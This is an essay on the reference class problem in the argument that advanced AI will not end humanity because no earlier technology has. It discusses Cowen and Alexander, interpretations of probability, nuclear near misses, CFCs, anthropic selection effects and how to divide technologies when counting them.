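# The Reference Class Problem in Counting the Technologies Humanity Has Survived

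## The argument from survived technologies and the reference class problem

The argument from survived technologies holds that advanced AI will probably not destroy humanity, because no earlier technology has done so. Advanced AI here means AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work and can pursue goals over long periods. There is no long history of such systems from which to read off how often they end in catastrophe, so people who want a probability look to the technologies that came before. In numbered steps the argument runs:

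1. Many powerful technologies have appeared in human history.
2. None of them ended humanity.
3. Advanced AI is another powerful technology.
4. So advanced AI will probably not end humanity either.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, at least if "ended" means "drove to extinction", but people disagree about what follows from it. The argument treats earlier technologies as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. The frequency of the outcome in that class is called the base rate, and here it is zero. But advanced AI also belongs to many other classes, and the outcome is more common in some than in others. The reference class problem is that these frequencies don't determine which class to use.

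### Cowen's examples and Alexander's count

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, came close to the argument in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. He wrote that most living Americans have never experienced radical technological change, and that AI is about to end this. Nobody at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea of what would follow, he wrote, and he asked how well people had predicted the final impacts of fire. He connected the printing press with the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao and with the Wars of Religion, but left open whether one can blame the press for them. Still, he would take the printing press "in a heartbeat", and he thought it was good on net that people went ahead with fire.

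Cowen drew a position he called "radical agnosticism" from these cases. He argued that every specific scenario for AI is unlikely, including extinction, and that people should not be much impressed when someone describes one in detail. He supported work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and had funded some of it. He also held that the quiet stretch was ending whatever anyone did, so staying put was not an option.

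Cowen uses fire and the printing press in this post to illustrate both that people cannot foresee where a radical technology leads and that going ahead turned out well. Only the second point bears on a survival record, and Cowen never turned it into a count. When the online magazine The Free Press republished the essay as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), its editor's introduction named fire, the printing press, the car and the internet as technologies that nobody could stop. A technology can be both unstoppable and fatal, so a list that supports a claim about inevitability does not automatically support the claim that things turned out well.

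The count came from a critic, the blogger Scott Alexander, who replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Alexander accused Cowen of reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He had trouble finding a stronger version of the argument and offered three guesses. One was that the base rate for things killing humanity is very low, and that we should stay at that rate because the uncertainty about AI leaves no strong argument for moving away from it. As a source for the base rate, he imagined someone pointing to "a hundred major inventions since agriculture", none of which killed humanity, and concluding that the rate for major inventions is about 0%.

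Alexander wrote this sentence to reject it. He countered with a class that has the opposite record, species that produced a more intelligent successor, and said Cowen had given no reason to prefer one class to the other. His own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 33%. He also asked readers to imagine a starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. No such ship has ever killed humanity, but only because none has ever come, so it would be odd to take comfort from that record.

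Anyone who cites the hundred inventions as Cowen's argument is therefore citing an opponent's reconstruction, which gives a round number with no list to support it. The reconstruction is still useful because readers can at least check the claim "a hundred inventions, no extinctions". Cowen gives only a few examples, which he picked himself, so a reader cannot tell what record they are meant to represent. One oddity in the reconstruction is that counting "since agriculture" leaves out fire, which is one of Cowen's own examples.

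### The statistical syllogism

Logicians have a name for the step from a class to a member of it. A statistical syllogism has this form:

- A proportion *p* of the Fs are Gs.
- This case is an F.
- So the chance that this case is a G is *p*.

F is the reference class and G is the attribute. If 99% of people are taller than 26 inches, and all we know about Gareth is that he is a person, then there is a 99% chance that he is taller than 26 inches. Unlike a deductive argument, this one can have true premises and a false conclusion, since Gareth may be a baby. In the argument from survived technologies, F is "powerful technology" and G is "ended humanity".

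The fit is imperfect because the premise about Gareth concerns all people, whereas the premise about technologies concerns only those that have appeared so far. Anyone counting survived technologies must generalize from these to powerful technologies in general before applying anything to advanced AI. The philosophers Donald Williams and David Stove defended such generalizations on the grounds that the great majority of large samples roughly match the population they come from. If many balls drawn from an urn are all white, the urn probably holds few black ones. How few depends on how many balls were drawn, and a hundred inventions (or ten) is a small sample when the worry is about a rare black ball.

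The form of the argument is still reasonable. Insurers have set premiums by the same reasoning for centuries. Doctors prescribe a drug to a new patient because it cured some proportion of earlier patients, and passengers board aircraft without worry because nearly all flights land safely. The American philosopher Henry Kyburg even argued that every statement of probability rests on an inference of this type. A critic who rejects all forecasting from past cases would have to reject much other reasoning too, so the more promising objection is to the choice of F.

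### One flight, several crash rates

Suppose a passenger wants to know the chance that her flight will crash. She finds that the manufacturer's planes crash once in every 4 million flights, the airline's planes once in every million, and planes more than 25 years old, like hers, once in every 500,000. (The numbers are invented.) All three figures are correct and consistent, because each describes a different set of flights. Her flight belongs to all three sets, but the highest rate is eight times the lowest, so her estimate depends on which set she uses.

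She might sensibly look for flights that share all three features, but that narrower set may hold a few thousand flights and no crashes, which tells her little about a risk of this size. The route, the weather and the pilot's experience all plausibly matter too, and if she includes enough features, the class shrinks to the single flight she is about to board, which has no record.

The English logician John Venn worked through this difficulty in a treatise on probability that philosophers usually cite in its 1876 edition. He observed that every individual thing has indefinitely many properties, each of which places it in another class. His example was a man named John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. In the example, 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. These statistics can all be true, yet they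 give different chances that John Smith will live another year. Venn contrasted this with ordinary logic, where true general statements can never conflict about a particular man. If no one with this cancer lives five years, then John Smith will not, and no other true statement about men or about India can imply otherwise.

Venn thought the problem fairly mild when the classes are nested, as Englishmen are within men and men within mammals. Wider classes then give vaguer guidance, but the figures seldom conflict badly. The problem is much worse when the classes only overlap. He imagined that living in Madeira harmed nine in ten Englishmen and benefited nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both figures apply to a consumptive Englishman, but they support opposite advice. They are also compatible with almost any outcome for consumptive Englishmen as a group, since nearly all of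 them might die in Madeira or nearly all might recover. One may suspect that the state of a man's lungs affects his health more than his birthplace does, but that suspicion rests on knowledge about lungs that the two figures don't provide.

Venn's two replies show why advanced AI is a harder case than John Smith. The first was to gather statistics on consumptive Englishmen as a separate group, which would replace both tables. For advanced AI, that would mean a record of earlier advanced AI systems and how things went for the people who built them, and no such record exists. His other reply was that probability concerns what happens on average in a long series of cases, not what happens to John Smith. An insurance office that sells policies to thousands of people can therefore use either table and be roughly right in the long run. People who ask whether advanced AI will end humanity are asking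 about a single case, as John Smith's was, and have no long series to average over.

### From a difficulty for frequencies to a difficulty for everyone

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named the reference class problem, and in 1949 he stated it much as textbooks do now. To find the probability of a single future event, we must first put the event into a suitable class, and different classes give different probabilities. He also proposed a rule for choosing among the classes. Reichenbach was a frequentist, so he took probability to be the frequency of an outcome in a long series of cases. The problem is acute for frequentists because a single event has no frequency by itself. For a long time, many philosophers took the problem as a reason to reject frequentism and assumed that other accounts of probability avoided it.

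Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the four main alternatives to frequentism (the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability) each have versions that run into their own reference class problem.

On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the outcome occurs, so choosing a reference class becomes choosing how to divide up the possibilities. Another of Alexander's guesses at Cowen's meaning, in Astral Codex Ten, is that there are perhaps a hundred ways the future with AI could go and dying is one of them, so the chance of dying is 1%. By the same reasoning, thinking up another hundred scenarios in which people survive would lower the chance to 0.5%. Alexander objected that nobody has shown the scenarios to be equally specific or equally likely, and without that the division is arbitrary.

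The logical interpretation treats probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, much as premises support a conclusion. Rudolf Carnap developed detailed systems of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that his later formula contains a number that sets how fast observations outweigh an initial even split between the possibilities, and that critics doubt logic can determine this number. The results also depend on the language used to describe the evidence. The entry cites the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that it is trivial to say the future will resemble the past in some respect, and contradictory to say it will do so in every respect. Advanced AI will resemble fire and printing in some respects, but the argument from survived technologies works only if AI resembles them in whatever kept them from killing everyone.

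Carnap also required that one reason from all the evidence one has. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, compared the reference class problem with this requirement and pointed out a circularity. The right class for estimating how long he will live, he wrote, seems to depend on all the evidence relevant to his longevity, yet it is unclear which evidence is relevant without already appealing to probabilities. Counting technologies involves the same circularity. Advanced AI, unlike gunpowder, can pursue goals. This difference matters if goal-pursuing technologies are more likely to end humanity, but that is close to what the count was supposed to help us find out.

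A propensity is a physical tendency, such as the tendency of a worn turbine blade to break. To identify a propensity, we have to specify which features of the set-up to hold fixed, so the passenger still has to ask whether to consider the tendency of aircraft of this model or of this one airframe in today's weather.

That leaves the subjectivist interpretation, on which a probability is someone's degree of belief, usually measured by bets. If you think two pence is a fair price for a bet that pays a pound if an event occurs, your degree of belief in the event is 2%. This measure is hard to apply to extinction, since nobody would be there to collect. The loosest respectable form of the view requires only coherence, meaning that a person's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, so that no one can sell that person a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

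Subjectivism of that loose kind escapes the reference class problem, but it gives no guidance on what to believe. A person who gives extinction from AI a chance of 0.1% and a person who gives it 33% can both be coherent, and the theory gives neither a reason to change their estimate. Hájek called accounts that escape in ways like this "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's reasoning or conduct. Requiring beliefs to respect known frequencies makes the theory informative again, but then one has to say which frequencies, so even a person who calls their number a personal estimate must choose a reference class. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, made a similar argument about medicine. Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors treat the probability for an individual patient as a degree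 of belief, which he thought would avoid some important problems. Devanesan answered that this does not address the real difficulty, which is deciding which objective considerations should count in the individual case.

Hájek separated two questions. The metaphysical one is whether a single case has one right probability, and he thought this problem could be dissolved. On his view, probability is fundamentally a relation between an outcome and a condition. P(crash | this manufacturer) and P(crash | this airline) are different quantities, so it is no more mysterious that their values differ than that a town is near one city and far from another. There is no further, unconditional P(crash) to discover. Similarly, P(extinction | powerful technology) may be tiny while P(extinction | some other description of advanced AI) is large, and both values can be correct.

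The epistemological problem is which of these probabilities should guide us when we have to act, and Hájek conceded that it remains. The passenger still has to decide whether to board. This half of the reference class problem is the one that matters for the argument from survived technologies. Even if a defender is right that humanity has survived every technology so far, they still have to explain why that record should set our expectations for advanced AI, rather than the record of some other class that includes it.

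### A list to count with

Forecasters call a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out an outside view, and one based on the particular features and workings of the case at hand an inside view. In the exchange between Cowen and his opponents, the argument from survived technologies is an outside view, and an account of how a particular AI system might acquire dangerous goals and act on them is an inside view. Part of Cowen's complaint on Marginal Revolution was that long inside-view arguments give people an illusion of predictability. The reference class problem shows that the outside view involves judgement too, although that judgement is easier to overlook because it comes before the arithmetic.

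The effect of that judgement is easiest to see with a fixed list. The sample list has ten survived technologies:

- controlled fire
- farming
- gunpowder
- printing
- steam power
- electricity
- synthetic chemicals
- nuclear fission
- genetic engineering
- the internet

These ten technologies are a plausible first draft that someone might write in a few minutes when asked for examples. Humanity has survived all ten so far, so the raw count is ten technologies and no extinctions. Alexander's cut-off at agriculture would reduce the ten to nine, or to eight if agriculture itself is excluded.

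Turning the raw score into a probability for advanced AI requires several choices. One is the outcome threshold, which is how much harm a technology must cause to count as not survived. Another is whether nuclear fission can count as survived while nuclear arsenals still exist. A third is the grain, or how finely to divide technologies before counting them. Electricity is one entry on the list, but someone else could list the generator, the electric motor and the telegraph separately, and the entry "synthetic chemicals" covers thousands of products.

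Ten safe cases do not show that the chance of failure is zero. Anyone making the argument therefore needs a formula to estimate that chance from the count, and different standard formulas give different answers. The class may also be too broad, since printing and nuclear fission have little in common as threats to human survival. A class of only dangerous technologies would be shorter and perhaps more relevant. Whether advanced AI belongs in any such class is a separate question, because no technology on the list makes plans. If an opponent proposes a different class with a much worse record, the person making the argument has to compare the two classes or combine them.

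## Choosing what counts as surviving a technology

All ten technologies on the sample list count as survived if "survived" means that a technology has not driven humanity extinct so far. A technology that killed a tenth of the world's population would also pass that test, and one that will cause a disaster in 2060 passes every test in 2026. Anyone who counts survived technologies therefore has to choose how severe the harm must be and the date by which it must have happened.

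### The sample list at three thresholds

Extinction is the easiest threshold to apply, because it has happened only if nobody is left. A workable definition of civilisational collapse is that most of the world loses its governments, cities and long-distance trade for at least a generation. The threshold used here for a global catastrophe is ten million deaths within ten years on more than one continent, though one million or a hundred million would also be reasonable. In the table, "open" means that the technology has not caused the outcome but people seriously worry it still could.

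| Technology | Extinction | Collapse of civilisation | Catastrophe on a global scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled fire | Survived | Survived | Disputed: household smoke |
| Farming | Survived | Survived | Disputed: epidemics |
| Gunpowder | Survived | Survived | Disputed: modern wars |
| Printing | Survived | Survived | Disputed: religious and political violence |
| Steam power | Survived | Survived | Disputed: coal smoke and warming |
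| Electricity | Survived | Survived | Survived |
| Synthetic chemicals | Survived | Survived | Disputed: poisons and pollution |
| Nuclear fission | Open | Open | Open |
| Genetic engineering | Open | Open | Disputed: origin of COVID-19 |
| The internet | Survived | Open | Open |

Humanity has clearly survived eight technologies if the threshold is extinction, seven if it is collapse, and only electricity at the lowest threshold. Several cells in the table are judgement calls, but the count would still fall from left to right if two or three of them changed.

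Most of the disputes are about blame. The two world wars killed tens of millions of people, but guns were one cause among many, and the governments that chose to fight were another. Cowen left open whether to blame the printing press for the Wars of Religion. Measles needs large, settled populations to keep circulating, so farming made its epidemics possible, though no one intended them. Some people believe the virus behind COVID-19 was engineered, although most US intelligence agencies judged that it was not. Fire raises the question of whether a steady toll counts as a catastrophe. The World Health Organization attributes roughly three million deaths a year to smoke from household fuels, which passes ten million in four years, yet few people would call this a catastrophe.

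A defender of the argument can answer that only the left-hand column matters, because the claim about AI concerns extinction. They are right that the threshold in the count should match the threshold in the conclusion. But nobody alive could ever write "failed" in that column, however dangerous the technologies had been. People could survive to record a failure only at the lower thresholds, and at those thresholds the record includes failures.

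### Open records

People have not destroyed themselves with nuclear weapons or genetic engineering, but they still have both. Statisticians call such records right-censored, because the count stops today and the outcome may come later. A doctor running a five-year drug trial with ten patients cannot report that all ten survived five years if two of them joined last month, even though both are still alive. Likewise, we can say only that nuclear weapons have not yet failed, which is a weaker claim than that they are safe.

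Strictly, the outcome is not yet settled for any technology on the list, since people still light fires and print books. Nuclear weapons stand out because military planners can describe how a war might kill much of humanity, whereas nobody has a credible account of how printing would. This judgement depends on how each technology works, so it belongs to the inside view. Even a forecaster who wants to rely on the outside view alone needs this judgement to decide which technologies humanity has already survived.

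Dropping the open entries would also be a mistake, because decades without disaster are some evidence. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics for such data, counts them as partial trials. Suppose that half of all technologies capable of ending humanity would do so within 100 years of their first use, at a steady rate. Such a technology would have about a 43% chance of ending humanity within 81 years, the time nuclear weapons have existed, so nuclear weapons count as roughly 0.43 of a finished trial. Genetic engineering, which dates from 1973, counts as 0.31. These fractions are approximations that work when the chance of failure is small. The sample list then contains about 8.7 trials rather than ten. The total would be about 9.6 if the assumed period were 30 years, and about 8.1 if it were 1,000.

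The loss looks small because the total includes eight old technologies. If someone counted only nuclear weapons and genetic engineering, because they think these two are most like AI in their capacity for harm, the count would fall from two trials to about 0.74. Treating open records as finished inflates the count most for the most relevant cases, and a smaller count supports a less reassuring probability.

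A fixed time horizon avoids the half-credits. If surviving a technology means that it did not end humanity within 50 years of its first use, then humanity has survived both nuclear weapons and genetic engineering, since both have passed the 50-year mark. But the conclusion then covers only the first 50 years of advanced AI. It also assumes that dangerous technologies show their effects within 50 years, and some take longer.

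### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The entry for nuclear fission would look the same whether the decades since 1945 had been calm or terrifying. Many historians and security researchers think they were closer to terrifying. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the think tank Chatham House, lists 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which states came near to using nuclear weapons. In November 1979, operators at the North American air-defence command mistook an exercise tape for a real attack. A faulty computer chip caused another false alarm there seven months later. In 1995 the Russian military misidentified a research rocket. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) notes that the Soviet Union sent four submarines to the Atlantic during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, all with authority to launch a nuclear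 attack without approval from central command.

Lewis, Williams and their co-authors concluded that the world had been lucky, and that deterrence was not the only plausible explanation for its escape. They argued that on several occasions individuals had prevented disaster by using their own judgement, often against protocol. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, disagreed in *“On the brink”—really?* (2017). He reviewed 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful, and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war. Gavin (2020) made a related case against nuclear alarmism in *How Dangerous?*, writing that there had arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

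A near miss counts both for and against safety, because it is evidence that dangerous situations arise and also that something stopped this one. All 13 incidents ended without a nuclear detonation, but people dispute how likely each was to end in one. If the chance had been 50% each time, the chance of getting through all 13 would have been 1 in 8,192, so the record makes that hypothesis very hard to believe. If it had been 10% each time, the chance of getting through all 13 would have been about 25%, which takes only modest luck. With an incident roughly every three years, a 10% chance per incident means nuclear use about once in 30 years, and a 1% chance means about once in 300. The clean record is only three or four times as likely at 1% as at 10%.

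This arithmetic treats the incidents as independent, but three of the 13 were part of the Cuban crisis. The count of 13 is also uncertain. In a chapter published by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Bennett counted twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously contemplated using them or might have considered it, and separately thirteen close calls of accidental or unauthorised detonation. Near misses need their own threshold, and each of these researchers set it differently. Governments also keep secrets, and Lewis and colleagues warned that the lack of known incidents in China and North Korea does not show that there were none.

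President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "between one in three and even". Stigler (2016) questioned whether the threat was that serious in *The Danger of False Peril*. The peaceful outcome does little to show who was right, because even by Kennedy's estimate the crisis had at least an even chance of ending without war.

The years since are more informative. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who studies nuclear risk, thought an estimate of 10% a year for full-scale nuclear war was almost surely too high. At that rate, the chance of 75 years without such a war is about 1 in 2,700. At 1% a year it is about 47%, and at 0.1% about 93%. The absence of such a war is therefore strong evidence against the 10% estimate, but it helps little in choosing between 1% and 0.1%, even though most people would find a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war alarming.

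The next step is to examine what stopped each incident. Engineers can replace a faulty chip, and if officers are reliably prudent, as Tertrais found, the near misses are tests that the system passed. If the system depended on someone disobeying instructions, it is much less clear that the next person will do the same. Benoît Pelopidas, one of the Chatham House authors, argued in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself a danger. On that view, a long run of lucky escapes can make the next crisis worse if leaders mistake luck for control.

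None of these incidents was necessarily a near miss for extinction. Using one weapon by mistake need not lead to a full nuclear exchange, and a full exchange might leave many survivors. The near misses matter most if surviving a technology means avoiding a global catastrophe, because they are evidence about only one early step in the series of events that could lead to extinction.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

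Around 1930, manufacturers introduced synthetic chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), mainly to replace poisonous or flammable gases in refrigerators. For four decades CFCs looked like a clear improvement in safety, and someone counting technologies in 1970 would have listed them as safe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production.

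In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues published *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, a simulation in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By about 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer. Most of the damage came more than a century after the first CFC refrigerators, so a count that judged each technology after 50 years would have listed CFCs as survived.

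Newman and his colleagues simulated ozone loss rather than deaths, and they did not predict extinction. Their scenario is also extreme as a forecast, because it assumes that CFC production keeps growing for decades despite mounting damage. Without a treaty in 1987, governments would probably have acted later. Still, the simulation makes it plausible that unrestricted CFCs would have caused a global catastrophe.

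Whether to count CFCs as survived depends on what the count is meant to measure. They are a success if it measures how things turn out once people have noticed a danger and responded, but probably a failure at the lowest threshold if it measures how things turn out when people leave a technology alone. People who argue from survived technologies often switch from one measure to the other. A record that includes treaties, safety engineering and bans can support the forecast that people will cope with advanced AI by similar means, but it cannot show that those means are unnecessary, since they helped to produce the record.

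The ozone case also had features that made coping easier. Molina and Rowland published their warning 13 years before the treaty, the harm built up slowly, and manufacturers could develop substitutes. Anyone who cites CFCs as a reason for confidence about AI has to argue that AI would leave people about as much time to respond.

### Technologies that people chose not to build

The sample list contains only technologies that people built and used. If people tend to abandon the most dangerous ideas, the list leaves out the cases most likely to have ended badly.

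For AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collect cases in which someone could have expected large gains from a technology but held back because of harms that would have fallen on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* covers three cases that the group has investigated:

- geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), with an estimated value of one to ten trillion dollars a year by the middle of the century
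- nuclear power in some countries, worth one to ten billion dollars and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year
- vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which might have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic

These cases are good evidence that people sometimes turn down technologies of great value, but they do little to show that the rejected technologies were deadly. In two of the three cases, AI Impacts counted lives lost because of restraint. The group also names candidates it has not investigated, including nanotechnology, human genetic engineering, the use of nuclear explosives in construction, and CFCs themselves. Some of these might have turned out badly, but nobody has a tested list of technologies that would have ended humanity if built.

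Leaving out rejected technologies could bias the count. Suppose people seriously considered 15 powerful technologies, built the ten on the sample list and rejected five. The record would contain ten built technologies and no extinctions whether the five rejected ones were all harmless or all fatal. But the failure rate among the 15 would be zero if they were harmless and one in three if they were fatal.

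A defender can reply that the relevant class is technologies people built, and that advanced AI would belong to it. That reply works if developers would build advanced AI only after the kind of scrutiny that led people to reject the five fatal technologies. If commercial or military competition pushes them to build it regardless, it resembles the rejected technologies more than the ten on the list. The record of survival then partly reflects a habit of caution, and we cannot tell from the record whether developers are applying that caution to AI.

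### Observation selection

An extinction would also be missing from the record, because no one would be left to write it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that this distorts estimates of risk. They wrote mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and warned that it is generally hard to learn about human-made hazards from deep history. But if their reasoning is right, it threatens any argument from humanity's survival.

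Their basic model has two numbers. P is the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives if it does. Take P to be 50% and Q to be 10%, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Five hundred have no catastrophe. Of the 500 that do, 50 keep their inhabitants. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and only 50 of these, or one in 11, have a catastrophe in their past. In symbols, the chance that survivors find a catastrophe in their past is

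PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%.

The true chance is 50%, which is 5.5 times higher. The gap grows as catastrophes become deadlier. When Q is zero, every surviving observer finds a clean record, whatever the value of P. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events of this type. They applied this to a 1983 argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees that particle accelerators were safe because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues replied that this record should not reassure us, because nobody could have observed a different one.

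In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) objects that the argument ignores the evidence that survival itself provides. If catastrophes were frequent and deadly, humanity would probably not have lasted this long, so its survival is a reason to think they are rare. Thomas accepts that, among survivors, past catastrophes are rarer than their true chance would suggest. But in his model the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true chance, provided that the record is long enough.

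An example illustrates the cancellation. Q is still 10%, and the geological record covers eleven periods with a single eruption, which humanity survived. The example compares a high eruption rate of 1 in 2 per period with a low rate of 1 in 11.

- Humanity would last eleven periods with a chance of about 0.14% at the high rate and 39% at the low rate, so survival alone favours the low rate by about 280 to 1.
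- Among the worlds that last, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the high rate. Ćirković and colleagues drew attention to this effect.
- Taken together, the evidence favours the low rate by about 72 to 1.

Ćirković and colleagues calculated what survivors will probably see if the true rate is 1 in 2. Someone with a record needs to calculate the reverse, the probable rate given what they see, and must take into account that they survived.

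Thomas also addressed the worry that we could not have observed anything but our own survival. He imagined Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, a Martian who watches Earth from safety. Only Jill could have seen humanity die out, but both know how many generations have lived on Earth, how often volcanoes have erupted and that no eruption wiped out humanity. Jill should clearly treat humanity's long survival as evidence of low risk. Jack should reach the same conclusion, because he has the same facts and learns nothing more about volcanoes from knowing that he is Jack rather than Jill.

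The opposing intuition comes from cases such as a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has died of a heart attack. This is worthless as evidence for the diet, because he would have found centenarians anyway. If he had chosen ten young people at random and all ten had reached 100, the result would be impressive. In Thomas's analysis, Jack's evidence is as good as the second study's. Thomas's reply does not solve the separate problem of technologies that people declined to build. If developers rejected the dangerous ideas in advance, the sample list resembles a study that recruited only healthy volunteers.

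Thomas acknowledged that one assumption in his reply is contentious, namely that people should match their expectations to known chances in ordinary situations, when they know who they are. Some theories of self-location start instead with a person who knows only that they exist. For such a person, learning their identity can favour worlds with fewer people. If one possible world holds ten people and another holds 100, being a particular one of them is ten times more likely in the smaller world. This kind of reasoning leads to the Doomsday Argument, which holds that humanity will probably end soon. In *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), Thomas defended a principle about chances that blocks the argument, and his later reply draws on the same view.

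Rejecting that view does not automatically bring back the anthropic shadow. The LessWrong essay *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that the shadow also fails under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a rival approach in which you reason as if you were randomly drawn from the observers who actually exist. The essay considers a high-risk hypothesis, under which humanity had a 1% chance of avoiding nuclear extinction, and a low-risk hypothesis, under which it had a 90% chance. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, humanity's survival lowers the probability of the high-risk one to 1.1%.

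The selection argument therefore does not make humanity's record worthless. But Thomas's model repeats a single, constant chance over many generations, whereas the sample list has ten very different technologies, and there is no obvious reason to give fire and fission the same chance of ending humanity. Survival is also weak evidence for distinguishing between moderate risks. If the essay's two hypotheses had put the chance of extinction at 10% and 1%, survival would have lowered the probability of the more dangerous one only from 50% to about 48%.

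## Choosing what counts as one technology

Technologies, unlike years or human generations, do not come in ready-made units. Splitting the entry for electricity into several machines increases the number of survived technologies without changing anything about the past. This choice matters because the standard formulas for estimating risk from a clean record all give a lower risk when the record is longer.

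### Technologies inside technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur defined a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose, and *The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) applies this definition to the jet engine. A jet engine has a compressor, a combustion system and a turbine. The turbine needs a system to cool its blades, and the compressor needs one to control surges in pressure. Each of these parts serves a purpose, so each is a technology by the same definition, and so are its own parts. Arthur found that such hierarchies can be five or six layers deep. Nothing about the engine makes one layer the right one to count. The layers also continue upwards, since the engine is part of an aircraft and the aircraft is part of an airline or an air force.

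Technologies also overlap through their ancestry. In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from his book *The Nature of Technology* (2009), Arthur argued that people build every new technology out of existing ones. One of his examples is the triode, a vacuum tube to which Lee de Forest added a third electrode in the early 1900s to detect radio signals better. By 1912 several engineers had used it to build a working amplifier. With slightly different circuits, they could generate pure radio waves, which later made radio broadcasting possible. The triode could also act as a switch, and engineers combined these switches into logic circuits and early computers. A count could therefore treat radio and computing as two technologies or as two uses of one.

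Arthur considered penicillin as a possible exception to the idea that technologies come from earlier technologies, since it seems to come from a mould. He answered that chemists needed existing processes to isolate, purify and produce it. He conceded that it is "to some degree a matter of taste" which of these processes count as its parents.

The sample list has the same overlaps. A nuclear power station uses fission to boil water and the steam to drive a turbine that generates electricity, so a single plant uses three of the ten technologies listed.

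### Four ways to divide technologies

A count needs a rule for where one technology stops and the next begins. The main options are to divide technologies by physical principle, function, artefact or economic role.

Arthur divided technologies by principle. In his 2007 paper, he defined a technology as radically new if it achieves its purpose by a principle new to that purpose. In the 1930s people detected distant aircraft by listening, whereas radar picked up the echoes of radio pulses, so radar was radically new. James Watt added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's steam engine but kept its principle, so Arthur classed Watt's engine as an improvement, though a hugely important one for the economy.

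This rule can help in counting risks, because a technology's principle limits how much harm it can do. No chemical explosive releases nearly as much energy per kilogram as fission does. But the rule also counts the musket and the machine gun as one technology, since both burn powder to drive a bullet down a barrel. Many technologies also use several principles at once. A laser printer depends on both a focused beam of light and the attraction between opposite charges. *An -ology of technology*, a review of Arthur's book in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions two physical effects behind the jet engine. Arthur accepted that his rule leaves grey areas.

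Dividing technologies by function puts gunpowder with the atomic bomb, and printing with the internet. That suits someone who thinks the danger lies in what people want to do with a technology. But one technology often has several functions. The Haber process makes ammonia, which farmers use as fertiliser and which German factories turned into explosives during the First World War. Arthur observed that a computer has no single purpose.

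Artefacts, such as dynamos and missiles, are the easiest unit to count because one can point at them. Deciding which artefacts make up a technology is harder. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, treat electricity as an evolving body of knowledge about how to generate and distribute current. They argue that the dynamo, the alternator, the rotary converter, the transformer and transmission lines all contributed, and that none of these was the critical invention. The economic historian Alexander Field had called the steam turbine the critical invention, but they regard it as a complement to electricity and not a part of it. Artefacts also change. An electronic computer of 1945 was very different from one of 1950 or 1955, so a strict count of artefacts would treat them as separate technologies.

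Economists tend to divide technologies by their role in the economy. *Technology and Development*, a working paper from the Center for Global Development, separates technologies of production from technologies of consumption, though a car or a phone can be either. The best-known economic category is the general-purpose technology, which people use across most of an economy and which makes many further inventions possible. Bekar and colleagues identify these technologies by six characteristics, including a wide range of applications and a lack of close substitutes. But they place all technologies on a continuum and expect some to fall just short of qualifying.

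A technology's economic role is a poor guide to its danger. Bekar and colleagues count lasers as a general-purpose technology because people use them in astronomy, hospitals and shops, but lasers fit into the existing economy with little disruption. Nuclear weapons have few economic uses but could do enormous harm.

The sample list mixes all four rules. Nuclear fission is a physical principle, farming is a function, the internet is an artefact, and electricity is included mainly for its economic role. Sorting the ten entries by function would leave about five groups: energy, food and medicine, weapons, communication, and materials. Fission would belong to two of them. Sorting by artefact would produce thousands of entries.

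### Lists made for other purposes

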